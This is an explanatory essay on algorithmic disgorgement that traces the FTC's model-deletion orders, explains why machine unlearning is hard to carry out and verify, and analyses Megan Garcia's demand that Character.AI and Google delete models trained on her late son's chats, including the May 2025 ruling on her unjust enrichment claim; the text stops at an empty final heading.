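# Megan Garcia's demand that Character.AI give up models trained on her son's data

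## How US regulators came to order the deletion of AI models

Megan Garcia is the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old user of the chatbot app Character.AI who died by suicide. In October 2024 she sued the app's maker, Character Technologies; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google in federal court in Florida. Besides damages, she asked the court to stop the company from training its AI on her son's chats and to make it delete models built on data it had obtained improperly. Lawyers call this kind of deletion algorithmic disgorgement, which *America's Next "Stop Model!"* (Hutson and Winters, 2022) defines as, in effect, the destruction of algorithms and models built on unfairly or deceptively sourced data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection and children's online privacy law, had been ordering it since 2019, and most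 of what is known about the remedy in practice comes from a handful of FTC cases.

### Why deleting a chat leaves the model unchanged

Futurism reported that Character.AI's terms of use give the company sweeping rights over what people type into the app, and that it uses the conversations to further train its AI. Garcia told the magazine that this meant "your most intimate thoughts and impressions." *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company confirms the practice in its training documentation and acknowledges that the data may contain personal information.

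A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to predict what comes next in a text. Developers first train it on huge quantities of general text, then fine-tune it (also called post-training) on a smaller, more specific collection that often includes users' chats. The training program feeds in part of a conversation, measures how far the model's prediction was from the actual continuation (or from a reply that users rated highly), and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After many such adjustments, the developer saves the weights in a file, separate from the database that holds the chats.

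If the company deletes one user's log from the database, the numbers in the model file don't change. Most chats leave only a minute change in the model's style or vocabulary. But models also memorize some passages, which outsiders can sometimes extract. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022) gives this as a reason why deletion duties should cover models as well as data. A chatbot's memory feature works differently. In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) described a memory sophisticated enough to capture a psychiatric profile of a child. If such a profile is stored as text that the app feeds back into each session, deleting the text removes the profile.

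Suppose a company earns $2 million from a chatbot that it trained partly on children's chats it had no right to use. A court that orders disgorgement of profits takes some or all of the $2 million, but the chatbot keeps running. An order to delete the data removes the chats from the company's database but also leaves the chatbot running. Algorithmic disgorgement, which the FTC's clauses express as "delete or destroy," requires the company to destroy the model's weights and start over with data it may lawfully use. Machine unlearning is an engineering technique in which the company tries to alter the weights so that the model behaves as though it had never been trained on the chats, while keeping the rest of the model. Technical writers blur these last two. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treats model disgorgement and unlearning together, as ways of cancelling the effect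 of problematic training data.

### The orders, 2019 to 2023

The remedy first appeared in a case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that was already bankrupt. The company had wanted to score American voters by personality, and in 2014 it worked with a researcher, Aleksandr Kogan, on a Facebook app that came with a paid survey. Half of the participants at first refused to share their Facebook data, so the app's makers added a promise that it would not download names or any other identifiable information. It collected Facebook user IDs anyway. According to Commissioner Phillips in *Opinion of the Commission*, roughly 250,000 to 270,000 people authorized the app, which gave the company data on 50 to 65 million of their friends. Kogan used the survey answers to train an algorithm that predicted personality from page "likes" alone, then ran it on the friends, who had not taken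 the survey.

Cambridge Analytica did not respond to the complaint, so the FTC took the facts as alleged and ruled in November 2019. The *Final Order* imposed no fine but gave the company ten days to destroy the Facebook data and "any information or work product, including any algorithms or equations," that originated from it in whole or in part. The agency does not seem to have regarded this as a landmark, since its press release mentions the deletion of personal information but not of algorithms.

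Everalbum was an operating business that ran a photo storage app called Ever. It used customers' photos to develop facial recognition software, which it sold to businesses under a different name, as Harvard JOLT recounts. According to the FTC, the company told users that it would not apply face recognition unless they switched it on, but it was on for everyone outside three US states and the European Union, and they could not turn it off. Everalbum also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement became final in May 2021, again without a fine. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* defines "Affected Work Product," a term that recurs in later orders, as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the biometric data of Ever's users. Everalbum had 90 days to destroy all of these models and algorithms.

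That clause has no exception for consent, although a neighboring paragraph let Everalbum keep the face measurements of any user who expressly consented. Everalbum therefore had to delete any model built with even one Ever user's face, whether or not that user had consented. In a statement that Gesser, Rubin and Gressel quote, Commissioner Rohit Chopra welcomed the settlement as an "important course correction" because the agency had previously let violators keep technology that drew much of its value from ill-gotten data. The Quint's *Death to Algorithms* notes that Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then acting chair, called it "a novel algorithmic disgorgement remedy."

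The FTC extended the remedy to children's data in 2022, in a case over Kurbo, a weight-loss app that WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) marketed to children as young as eight. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires a parent's consent before a service collects personal data online from a child under 13. The FTC (2022) alleged that the sign-up process encouraged younger children to claim they were over 13, and that hundreds of them later corrected their birth dates in the app and kept using it. WW paid $1.5 million. It also had to delete the data and, within 90 days, any "Affected Work Product." *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) reproduces the definition of that term, which this time covered every model or algorithm built even partly on the personal information of Kurbo's child users. It is unclear whether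 any such models existed. Davis Wright Tremaine objected in *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) that algorithms were not the real issue in the case, and suspected that the clause was becoming standard.

In May 2023 the FTC announced a settlement with Amazon over children's Alexa voice recordings. Amazon had kept the recordings indefinitely, and when parents asked for deletion, it failed to remove the transcripts from all of its databases. The FTC alleged that Amazon used unlawfully retained data to improve the Alexa algorithm, and that children's recordings were valuable for this because children speak differently from adults. The terms the agency listed were a $25 million penalty, deletion of recordings and inactive child accounts, and a ban on building or improving any data product with data that customers had asked Amazon to delete. They did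 not require Amazon to destroy speech models it had already trained.

Ring, Amazon's home camera company, did have to give up models. The FTC alleged that it had let any employee or contractor view customers' private videos. According to Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Order Against Home Security Camera Company Ring*, the company would pay $5.8 million and delete the recordings that staff had reviewed and annotated for research, plus any models or algorithms developed from that work. The order that the court entered (FTC, 2023) used a narrower definition, covering only models that are identified, or reasonably identifiable, as products of those videos. On its face, that wording requires a company to delete less if it kept poor records of what went into which model.

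The school platform Edmodo also accepted a model-deletion clause (Locke Lord, 2024). The Rite Aid case, in December 2023, was different. The pharmacy chain had used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and the FTC's complaint was mainly about how carelessly it ran the system, which produced false matches that led staff to confront innocent customers. The settlement imposed no fine, but it barred Rite Aid from using the technology for five years and made it delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. Mintz (2024) counts this as another case of algorithmic disgorgement, while *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* calls it an expansion. The paper separates "data-based" disgorgement, which destroys a model because of how the company got the data, from "use-based" disgorgement, which destroys it because of what the company did with the model. Garcia's suit would raise both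 complaints.

The orders require companies to swear under penalty of perjury that they deleted the models, but the public rarely sees these statements. World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* recounts an exception, in which the agency agreed to publish Everalbum's compliance report after an advocacy group asked it to. In that report, signed by its chief executive in May 2022, Paravision (Everalbum's new name) affirms that it submitted statements confirming the deletions. The report mentions no outside inspection. Sworn statements carry some weight because perjury is a crime, but assurances of deletion can fail, as they did in the Cambridge Analytica case. Kogan and an affiliate of the company had certified to Facebook that they had deleted the app's data, but the FTC found in 2019 that people or firms still held the data or models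 based on it.

The FTC seems to have since kept the remedy as an option but mostly stopped using it. In March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures," though "all options are definitely on the table," according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. On the same day the FTC released a settlement with the dating company OkCupid. Clarifai, an AI firm that had received about three million of OkCupid's users' photos in 2014, certified to the FTC a week later that it had deleted the photos and the face recognition models it had trained on them. The only source for this is a minor outlet, Tech and Business, in *Clarifai deletes 3M OkCupid photos after FTC privacy settlement*. In June 2026 the FTC finalized an order against an education technology company after a breach that exposed 10.1 million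 students' data. Alston & Bird's description of the terms covers deleting and minimizing data but doesn't mention models. State attorneys general still cited the FTC's older orders in Character.AI's bankruptcy in November 2026.

### Where the power comes from

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce and lets the agency order a company to cease and desist, but it does not mention algorithms. In his opinion in the Cambridge Analytica case, which no one appeared to contest, Phillips relied on old Supreme Court decisions that allow the FTC to frame an order "broadly enough to prevent respondents from engaging in similarly illegal practices." He described the deletion paragraph in a single sentence and did not argue that this power covers destroying an algorithm.

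Cases under COPPA go to a federal court, usually through the Justice Department, and can bring civil penalties. A first violation of section 5 alone cannot. This explains most of the pattern in the money: Kurbo and Alexa were COPPA cases, Everalbum was not. (Ring's $5.8 million was for customer refunds, which a company can agree to in a settlement.)

In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court narrowed the agency's options further. For decades the FTC had recovered money from wrongdoers under section 13(b) of its statute, which allows it to seek injunctions in court. The justices held unanimously that an injunction under that section does not include restitution or disgorgement of profits. The ruling does not bar model deletion, which involves no payment, and if anything it made deletion more attractive by removing an alternative. The FTC had already adopted the remedy in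 its Everalbum settlement, announced three months earlier. But because the Court read section 13(b) as a power to stop present and future wrongs, a company might argue that destroying a finished model punishes a past one. The obvious reply is that the company uses the data again every time it runs the model.

Courts have rarely had to choose between these positions. Cambridge Analytica lost by default. The others signed consent orders, in which a company accepts terms to settle a government case. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations and waived judicial review; Ring waived its right to appeal. A judge who signs a consent order does not have to decide whether the FTC could have won the same terms in a contested case. So the orders are much better evidence of what companies will accept than of what a court would impose on a defendant who objected.

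### Is it proportionate?

*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* bases the remedy on two principles: nobody should profit from their own wrong, and consumer protection law should prevent mass harm. The deterrence argument follows from the first. If a company is fined $1.5 million over a model worth $50 million, it still profits from breaking the law, and competitors who asked for consent are at a disadvantage. Deletion takes away the model whatever it is worth, so nobody has to price the data, which is nearly impossible for one person's chats.

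A company ordered to delete a model may lose far more than it gained from the wrong. Under an "in whole or in part" clause, data from one user in a million is enough to require deletion of the whole model, whereas ordinary disgorgement of profits tries to separate the tainted gain from the honest one. Defenders can answer that the company should bear the burden because it mixed the data and only it could have kept records that would allow a separation. That seems right for a company that deceived its users wholesale, but harsh for one that made an honest mistake about a few of them. The narrower Ring definition suggests that the FTC recognized some of this problem.

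Another objection is that deletion barely hurts a firm that can retrain. Paravision is the best evidence for this. Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision* reported that the company said it had already deleted the algorithms by the time the order became final. A year later, Paravision stated in its compliance report that the technology it sold had never been trained on Ever's data and ranked among the best in the world in US government tests. It lost the old models but kept its business, including any customers and know-how those models had helped it gain. One reply is that retraining on photos from people who agreed is what the law is meant to achieve. I think that answers the complaint about privacy but not the one about deterrence.

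Deletion can also hurt people who did nothing wrong, because it takes a service away from users and from businesses that have built products on the model. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) asked whether the Everalbum order destroyed intellectual property rights or only their use, and how far it extended to derived models. A grace period like Everalbum's 90 days reduces the harm to direct users, but it does little for a firm whose own model is indirectly derived from the deleted one.

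### Taking out one person's data

Machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of a person's data without deleting the whole model, seems like the natural answer to the proportionality problem. The simplest method is to retrain the model without that data. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) describes the search for an option between this impractical method and "the potentially illegal standard of doing nothing."

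A developer might train a model on the chats of one million users, taking 1,000 hours on a cluster of chips. Removing one user by full retraining would mean training on the other 999,999, which would take about 1,000 hours again if training time is proportional to the amount of data. If the developer had instead split the users at random into ten groups of 100,000, trained a separate model on each, and combined the models' outputs, only one model would have been trained on that user's data. Retraining that model would take 100 hours, 90% less than full retraining.

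The saving shrinks quickly as more people leave. If *k* users drop out together, the expected number of groups affected is 10 × (1 − 0.9^*k*). For ten users that is about 6.5 groups, or 650 hours of retraining. For thirty it is 9.6, so the developer might as well retrain everything. An order covering every child on a service would affect all ten groups, unless the developer had put the children's chats in a separate group, which it could drop without retraining anything. Separating the chats requires data provenance, a record of where training data came from, under what consent, and which models it went into. That record has to exist before training starts. Splitting the data may also make the combined system perform worse, since each part learns from only a tenth of it. If the chats were used only in fine-tuning, the developer can remove them with less retraining by going back to the saved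 weights from before that stage and repeating it without the chats.

Approximate methods adjust the finished weights by calculation instead of retraining the model. The algorithm in *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* needs storage that grows with the square of the number of weights. A model with a billion weights, small by current standards, would require storing 10^18 numbers, or about four million terabytes. The algorithm's guarantees also assume a well-behaved ("convex") training problem, which large neural networks do not have. The paper also reports a failure mode that affects all approximate unlearning. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) warns that regulators may yet rule out such methods.

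Unlearning is also hard to verify. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removing information from a model from suppressing it in the output. A filter that blocks a child's chat leaves the model's weights unchanged, and even a model retrained from scratch without the chat may produce something similar because it learned from other people who wrote in the same way. An auditor can prompt the model for the missing passage or test whether the model assigns it a suspiciously high probability, but a negative result doesn't prove that the information is gone. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), which is about auditing companies' compliance with unlearning duties, cites a 2024 conference paper whose title states its finding that verification of machine unlearning is fragile. Deleting the whole model is cruder but easier to check, because an inspector can look for the file.

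## What Garcia asked the court to order in October 2024

Garcia's lawyers, Matthew Bergman, Laura Marquez-Garrett, Glenn Draper and two colleagues, filed the *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) in federal court in Orlando. Most of its 93 pages are about how the company designed the app and what the app did to her son. But on the second page, Garcia said that protecting other children and halting the use of his "unlawfully harvested data" in training were more important than holding the defendants responsible for his death.

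### The allegations about data

Sewell used the app from April 2023 until February 2024, and from late 2023 he paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. Garcia alleged that Character.AI got minors' data by deception, because it marketed the app as suitable for children and its characters insisted they were real people. She argued that the company therefore had no right to the data but trained on it anyway, including chats in which, she alleged, its characters had sexually abused minors. A model trained on such chats tends to produce more of the same, so she argued that the harms done to Sewell "are now a part of its product."

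She made many of these claims "on information and belief", a legal phrase for what a client believes but cannot yet prove. Her best evidence on training was the company's own description of a "closed-loop strategy", in which it trained a model, ran its chatbots on that model, and used the resulting usage data for further training. This makes it likely that the company trained on some of Sewell's chats, but it doesn't show which ones or how much they affected the models.

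Garcia inferred from the app's finances that its real value lay mainly in the "highly personal and sensitive data" that users typed in. The app cost about $30 million a month to run and had about 139,000 paying subscribers, so she calculated that each would have had to pay roughly $215 a month for the company to break even. The inference is weak on its own, because investors often pay for start-ups that lose money if they expect growth or want the technology or staff. The terms of service are better evidence that the company at least wanted the data, because they gave it a "perpetual, irrevocable" license to "exploit, commercialize and otherwise use" what users wrote, and to pass those rights on to others.

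Google is part of the data claim because of a $2.7 billion deal it made with Character.AI in August 2024. Google hired Shazeer, De Freitas and several other employees, and licensed the language models that Character.AI had developed with users' data. The license was non-exclusive, so Character.AI kept its models, but it stopped building new ones, according to press reports that Garcia cited. It turned to fine-tuning open models from other developers, such as Meta's Llama. Garcia expected Google to build the licensed technology into Gemini, its own AI model. We can't infer the value of the chats from the price of the deal, because a large part of the money paid for people. Shazeer's share alone was $750 million to $1 billion, according to the complaint.

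### The five remedies

Garcia listed the remedies under her claim for unjust enrichment, which means that a defendant unfairly kept a benefit from the plaintiff without paying for it.

1. Disclosure of past use. Character.AI would tell the court how it collected data from users under 18, what it copied, how it used the data in training and fine-tuning, whether it gave the data any special treatment, and which other businesses received it.
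2. Labeling of future data. The defendants would label and track everything they collected from minors, including technical data about their devices, and open the records to outside scrutiny.
3. Limits on collection and use. These would cover the training of current and future models, and also product design, advertising and subscriptions.
4. Retraining and filters. The defendants would "remove and/or devalue" any model that repeatedly generated self-harm content, monitor and retrain such models before using them in chats, and filter what went in and came out.
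5. Deletion. The defendants would comply with "any algorithmic disgorgement order" to delete models developed with improperly obtained data, including minors' data.

Garcia listed the five remedies in what she called ascending order of "severity and ease of administrability". Deletion, the fifth, is therefore the harshest and, in her view, the easiest to administer, which makes sense if the alternative is supervising a company's training methods for years. But the request is oddly circular, because it asks the court to make the defendants obey a deletion order without saying who would issue the order or which models it would cover. None of the five expressly requires the company to delete the chats themselves, though the FTC's orders routinely did.

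The fourth remedy differs from the rest because it depends on what a model does, not on the data used to train it. It would cover a model trained entirely on licensed novels if that model kept producing self-harm content. This is a use-based remedy in the terms of *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, closer to a product recall than to taking away a wrongdoer's gains.

### Deleting a model or returning property

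Garcia also demanded algorithmic disgorgement in four other counts and in the closing list of requests (the "prayer for relief"). In Count III, which concerns laws against the sexual abuse and solicitation of minors, she demanded it along with punitive damages. In Counts IV and V, for negligent failure to warn and negligent design, she demanded it along with compensation. Item (h) of the prayer includes it in an injunction, together with the other data measures and warnings to parents.

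Garcia worded her request differently in Count XI, for the loss of her son's companionship. She asked for disgorgement "of the property belonging to Sewell and his Estate," whose continued use she said was "causing irreparable harm." In Count III, she also wrote of the "theft" of his property. In the unjust enrichment count, just before the five remedies, she wrote that the company should return "the value" of his data.

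These are three different requests, and only deletion would stop the company from running the model. If the chats are property, Garcia has a simple reason to get them back, but she needs a further argument for destroying a model that also contains millions of other people's writing. Her lawyers were most likely keeping several legal theories available, which is normal in a first complaint, especially for a remedy with so little law behind it.

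### Following one message

Suppose a 14-year-old tells a chatbot in November 2023 that he is nervous about a math test. The app stores the message in its chat log, and an engineer exports it with a batch of other chats into a training set. Character.AI trains its own model on that set, and Google gets a copy of the weights in August 2024. Character.AI then switches to an open model and fine-tunes it on a training set that still includes the message. The table shows what each remedy would do at each stage if the court ordered it in late 2024.

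| Where the message is | 1. Disclosure | 2. Labeling | 3. Limits on use | 4. Retraining and filters | 5. Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat log | Yes | No, the message is too old | Restricts use, but the company may keep it | No | No |
| Training set | Yes | No | Restricts further training | No | No |
| Character.AI's own model | Yes | No | Doesn't undo past training | Only if the model repeatedly produces self-harm content | Yes |
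| Google's licensed copy | Partly | No | Doesn't undo past training | Same condition, and only if Google uses it in chats | Yes, if the order binds Google |
| Later product on an open model | Yes | New messages only | Keeps the message out of later fine-tuning | Same condition | The fine-tuned version only |

Google's copy of the models is the hardest case. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide* (Miller and Lennett, 2024) reports that a Google spokesperson told The New York Times that the company had access to Character.AI's models but not its products or data. If so, the disclosure remedy would be incomplete, because it covers which businesses received the data but not which received the models. Not having the data also wouldn't help Google much under Garcia's theory, since the model weights would contain whatever the model learned from the chats.

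Garcia had sued Google itself, which gave her an advantage over the FTC in the Rite Aid settlement, where the agency could only make the company tell outside recipients to delete their models. But her prayer for relief is loosely drafted, asking for judgment "against Character.AI" and then for an order against "Defendants." If Google had already used the licensed model to improve Gemini, a court would also have to decide whether Gemini counts as developed with the chats.

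In the last row, Character.AI would have to delete the fine-tuned version, but it could download the original open model again and fine-tune it on other data. Meta built that original model, which is the expensive part of the product and never contained the message. The switch to open models therefore made deletion much less of a threat to the company than it would have been a year earlier.

### Whether the law supports the demand

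Under Florida law, a plaintiff who claims unjust enrichment must show that she gave the defendant a benefit, that the defendant knowingly accepted and kept it, and that keeping it without payment would be unfair. Garcia's data claim can succeed only if the chats were a benefit, the company kept them unjustly, the user agreement does not bar the claim, and a court can order deletion as a remedy.

Sewell's chats were plausibly a benefit to Character.AI, because the company collected them, claimed broad rights in them and trained on them. Unjust enrichment also suits privacy cases in general. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) notes that courts often struggle to put a price on a loss of privacy, and that unjust enrichment claims are based on the defendant's gain instead. But one teenager's chats may have added almost nothing to that gain, and the judge addressed the value of Sewell's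 data in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* of May 2025. Google has a further defense, because the Florida Supreme Court held in *Kopel v. Kopel* (2017) that the plaintiff must confer the benefit directly, and Sewell wrote to Character.AI's chatbots, not to Google.

Whether the company kept the benefit unjustly is more contested. It could answer that Sewell got a service in return that cost far more to run than he paid, and Garcia's own figures support that. Her reply was that Sewell "did not know or have any way to understand" what the company was taking, and that the service harmed him. This premise therefore depends on the rest of the case. A jury that believed her about the deception and the harm would be unlikely to see a fair exchange, but if it didn't believe her, the data claim would look like a complaint about an ordinary free app.

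The user agreement matters because Florida courts generally refuse an unjust enrichment claim when a valid contract covers the same subject. Garcia wrote that she had never agreed to any terms herself, that any agreement with her son was void as unconscionable, and that she was cancelling ("disaffirming") any such agreement. The law lets minors cancel most contracts, and she pointed out that she was acting before Sewell would have turned 18. This seems to be one of her stronger arguments. The company could still object that she was only "in the process of being appointed administrator" of his estate and perhaps lacked the authority to cancel for him. It could also argue that the cancellation ended its permission to use the chats but did not make the earlier training unlawful. Garcia would answer that cancelling a minor's contract undoes it from the start.

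A valid restitution claim wouldn't necessarily lead to deletion. Restitution usually ends in a payment, though sometimes a court hands over an asset. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* gives the example of an embezzler who puts $100,000 of an employer's money into a property that rises in value to $150,000; the employer may be able to take the whole property. But if the embezzler had bought a $1 million property with $900,000 of legitimate money and $100,000 of stolen money, the employer's natural claim would be to a tenth of it. A model trained on many people's chats is like the second property, except that nobody can hand over a tenth of a model. Garcia also wanted the model destroyed rather than handed to her, which would take a gain from the company without giving it to the estate.

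She could instead ask for deletion as an injunction. Under the usual test, as Wilf-Townsend describes it, a court considers whether the plaintiff has suffered irreparable injury, whether money would be inadequate, how the hardships compare, and what the public interest requires. The data claim helps with the first two. A court cannot easily put a dollar value on a dead child's private conversations. An order to make the app safer would protect other children, but the estate's only ongoing injury is the continued use of Sewell's chats. No court had ruled on model deletion when Wilf-Townsend wrote, so Garcia had no precedent for or against her.

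### Florida's consumer law and the gap in COPPA

The Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA) offered a more direct route to an injunction. Under the Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025), "anyone aggrieved" by a violation may sue to stop it, "without regard to any other remedy." A separate paragraph covers actual damages, so a plaintiff can ask for an order without putting a price on the data. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Miller and Lennett that the trade-practices claim was credible but that he expected the product-liability claims to be hard to win.

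Garcia also noted that Florida courts give "considerable weight" to federal interpretations of the FTC Act. This seems to link her case to the deletion orders, because if the FTC treats it as unlawful to train a model on deceptively obtained data, a Florida court should too. But the deference concerns what counts as unfair or deceptive. Neither that deference nor the FTC's consent orders settle what a judge may order in response.

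Surprisingly, Garcia barely used this route. The deceptive practices she listed in the FDUTPA count were mainly chatbots posing as humans or licensed therapists. She mentioned personal data only as one of the things that such deception leads users to hand over. Under that count, she asked for damages for the subscription, Sewell's therapy, his hospital costs and the disruption to his schooling, but not for an injunction or deletion. A judge could still order either, because the prayer for relief covers injunctions generally and the federal rules allow relief that a plaintiff is entitled to but did not request. FDUTPA excludes claims for personal injury or death, however, so the medical costs are easy to challenge. Garcia missed an opportunity to avoid that problem by seeking an injunction against training on Sewell's chats.

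None of the eleven counts relies on COPPA, the federal children's online privacy law. COPPA covers only children under 13. Sewell was born on March 31, 2009, and according to the complaint he started using the app on April 14, 2023, two weeks after he turned 14. Even if he had been 12, Garcia could not have sued under COPPA, because only the FTC and other public authorities can enforce it. The FTC had used COPPA to make Kurbo delete models built with children's data, but Garcia had to seek a similar remedy under general state law.

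### One child's claim and a model trained on millions of users

Garcia sued for herself and her son's estate, not as a class action for other children, yet the first three remedies cover all minors' data and the fifth would take a model away from every user. Wilf-Townsend warns that deletion could turn small private claims into "bet-the-company litigation." He thinks the FTC's early cases were easier to justify because the companies had built fairly specialized models largely from the unlawful data.

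The argument for deleting a model depends heavily on the stage of training at which Sewell's chats were used. Suppose they came to a million words, or about 1.3 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The complaint puts the largest publicly documented training set at about 18 trillion tokens. His share of a set that size would be about one part in 14 million, and it would be hard to argue that the model's value came from him. His share of a fine-tuning set of one billion tokens would still be small, at about one part in 770. If minors as a group had written a fifth of the fine-tuning chats, the case for deleting the fine-tuned version would be far stronger, but it would rest on wrongs done to children whom Garcia did not represent. A state enforcer doesn't have that difficulty, because the Florida Senate's *2023 Florida Statutes* (2023) allows it to seek an injunction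 and also to recover damages on behalf of many consumers.

Wilf-Townsend would have judges weigh the defendant's culpability, the hardship to each side and to third parties, and any milder alternatives. Culpability would favor Garcia if she could prove that the company sought out children for their data and knew the risks. Hardship probably favors the company, given how many users had done nothing wrong. The alternatives count against her, because she lists four of them in her complaint and says that any remedy should be "proportionate to the harms."

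Her best answer is that a single plaintiff sometimes needs an order that affects everyone. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), which limited federal judges' power to issue orders protecting people outside a case, the Supreme Court gave the example of a neighbor who plays loud music at night. A judge can order the neighbor to turn it off, even though the whole street benefits, because nobody can silence it for one household alone. The same reasoning would apply to a trained model if the company has no way to remove one person's chats from it. But if Character.AI had kept the saved weights and records it needed to redo the fine-tuning without Sewell's chats, a judge would have little reason to order more than that on his behalf. Only the company could know whether it had kept them, and Garcia's first remedy would have made it disclose roughly that information.

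## The 2025 ruling on Sewell's data and the settlement

Garcia amended her complaint in November 2024 and again in July 2025, and probably kept the demand for model deletion both times. Two days before the first amendment, one of her lawyers, Meetali Jain, named disgorgement as an aim of the case in a Center for Humane Technology podcast interview, *What Can We Do About Abusive AI Companions Like Character.AI?* (2024). She left open whether this would mean "destruction of the model" or something milder, such as removing the training data or retraining the model "with healthy prompts". These outcomes are very different, because retraining with healthy prompts is just more fine-tuning, which can change how a chatbot behaves but leaves in place much of what it learned from children's chats. Jain expected this to be decided in the "remedies phase", after a finding that the defendants were liable.

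In the November version, Garcia sued as the personal representative of Sewell's estate, no longer as someone waiting for that appointment. This seems to have strengthened her claim to cancel his user agreement on his behalf. The July version added detail about Google's role and the app's technical design, according to MLex's *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025). Shazeer's lawyers listed other changes in a court filing that Garcia later attached to her Senate testimony: Sewell's father joined as a plaintiff, Google's parent company Alphabet was no longer a defendant, and the complaint left out some claims that the judge had dismissed or the parties had agreed to withdraw. Neither account mentions a change to the data remedies.

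### The arguments about Sewell's data

In January 2025 the defendants moved to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they support a plausible legal claim, so neither side had to prove yet what had happened to the chats.

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarized both sides' arguments on unjust enrichment in its May 2025 order. Character.AI argued that it had given Sewell the app's premium features in return. This argument applies better to the subscription fee than to the data, because he had been typing messages into the free version for months before he subscribed. Google argued that it had received nothing directly from him.

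Garcia replied to Character.AI that she had cancelled any contract her son made as a minor, and that she could claim unjust enrichment as an alternative to a contract claim. Against Google, she argued that the company might have direct access to users' data, including Sewell's, which was a factual question the court could not yet resolve. She also argued that Google had benefited "even if indirectly" by getting models trained on that data.

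### How the judge decided

Judge Anne Conway applied the three elements of unjust enrichment and the rule in *Kopel v. Kopel* that the plaintiff must confer the benefit directly. Under that rule, she rejected Garcia's argument about Google's access to the models, holding that a model trained on users' chats was only an indirect benefit and could not support the claim.

Conway did, however, accept that access to the chats themselves could be a direct benefit. Garcia had alleged that Google received user data, including Sewell's, and Conway relied on *Coffey v. WCW & Air*, a 2018 federal decision under which a benefit can pass through an intermediary and still count as direct if the defendant "directly profited from" it and was involved in depriving the plaintiff of it. She added that discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, might disprove the allegation. Google had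 said that it had access to the models but not the data, whereas Futurism reported that the 2024 deal gave it access to data that Character.AI had collected.

The line between chats and models is a little odd from an engineering point of view. A company that wants a better chatbot may well prefer the finished model to the raw logs, since someone else has already paid to extract what is useful from them. But the direct-benefit rule sets an early cutoff, and without some cutoff, every business that licensed the model might owe something to every user whose chats went into it.

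The user agreement did not block the claim at this stage, because Garcia disputed that a contract existed and had cancelled any that did. Character.AI's remaining argument was that it had already compensated Sewell for what it received. Garcia had alleged that the defendants received monthly fees and "troves" of personal data from Sewell, and that they used the data to hold his attention and obtain more. Conway accepted that Sewell got access to the app in return, but she was "not prepared at this stage" to say that this was "adequate" compensation, or that his data was not an "extra" outside the user agreement.

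The idea of an "extra" comes from disputes over building and landscaping work. If a property owner has paid the main contractor in full, a subcontractor usually can't claim unjust enrichment from the owner. In *Rhythm & Hues v. Nature's Lawn Care* (2023), a Florida appeals court distinguished cases where evidence suggests that the owner and the subcontractor had agreed, by their conduct, on work beyond the main contract. By analogy, the subscription and the app would be the main contract, and Sewell's chats would be an extra that he supplied without payment.

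The analogy seems strained to me, because Character.AI's terms expressly covered what users wrote, and a 14-year-old chatting with a bot doesn't expect to be paid for it later. If Garcia had validly cancelled the agreement, there would be no main contract for the data to fall outside, and the claim would depend on whether the payment was adequate.

The figures in her complaint do not show that Sewell cost Character.AI more than he paid. Her estimate that each subscriber would have had to pay about $215 a month to cover running costs included the cost of serving free users. Character.AI claims more than 20 million monthly users, according to Futurism. Running costs of $30 million a month, spread over that many people, come to about $1.50 each. Sewell was a heavy user and surely cost more than average, but not necessarily more than the $9.99 a month he eventually paid. A full comparison would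 also include the value of his data, which nobody had estimated.

### What the ruling meant for model deletion

Conway's 49-page order contains nothing about disgorgement, model deletion or any of the five remedies. This was not a bad sign for Garcia, because a motion to dismiss tests whether the plaintiff has a claim, and the judge can usually leave remedies until the plaintiff has won.

The ruling helped Garcia because Conway accepted that a teenager's chats could count as a benefit to the company that collected them. The claim under which Garcia had listed her remedies could now go forward to discovery. But both of Conway's reasons for letting the claim survive suggest money as the remedy. If Character.AI paid too little for the chats, it can pay the difference, and if the chats were an extra benefit, it can pay for them, as a property owner would. Neither reason does much to justify destroying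 a model, unless the data is impossible to price.

Conway's holding on Google was a more definite setback for Garcia, who wanted to reach the licensed models. Conway had ruled that access to them was not a benefit that Sewell gave Google. If discovery had shown that Google received only the models, the unjust enrichment claim against it would have failed. Garcia would then have had to seek deletion of Google's copy under another claim, such as negligent design, for which she had also requested disgorgement. The holding did not affect Character.AI's own models, because Sewell had written directly to that company's app.

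Conway also let the claim under Florida's consumer protection law, FDUTPA, proceed. That claim was potentially the simplest route to an injunction, but she based her decision on characters that insisted they were real people, not on how the company obtained or used data. The only claim she dismissed on its merits was for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech under the First Amendment. For the product liability claims, she held that the app was a product insofar as the claims arose from defects in its design rather than the ideas expressed in it.

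### Garcia's own statements

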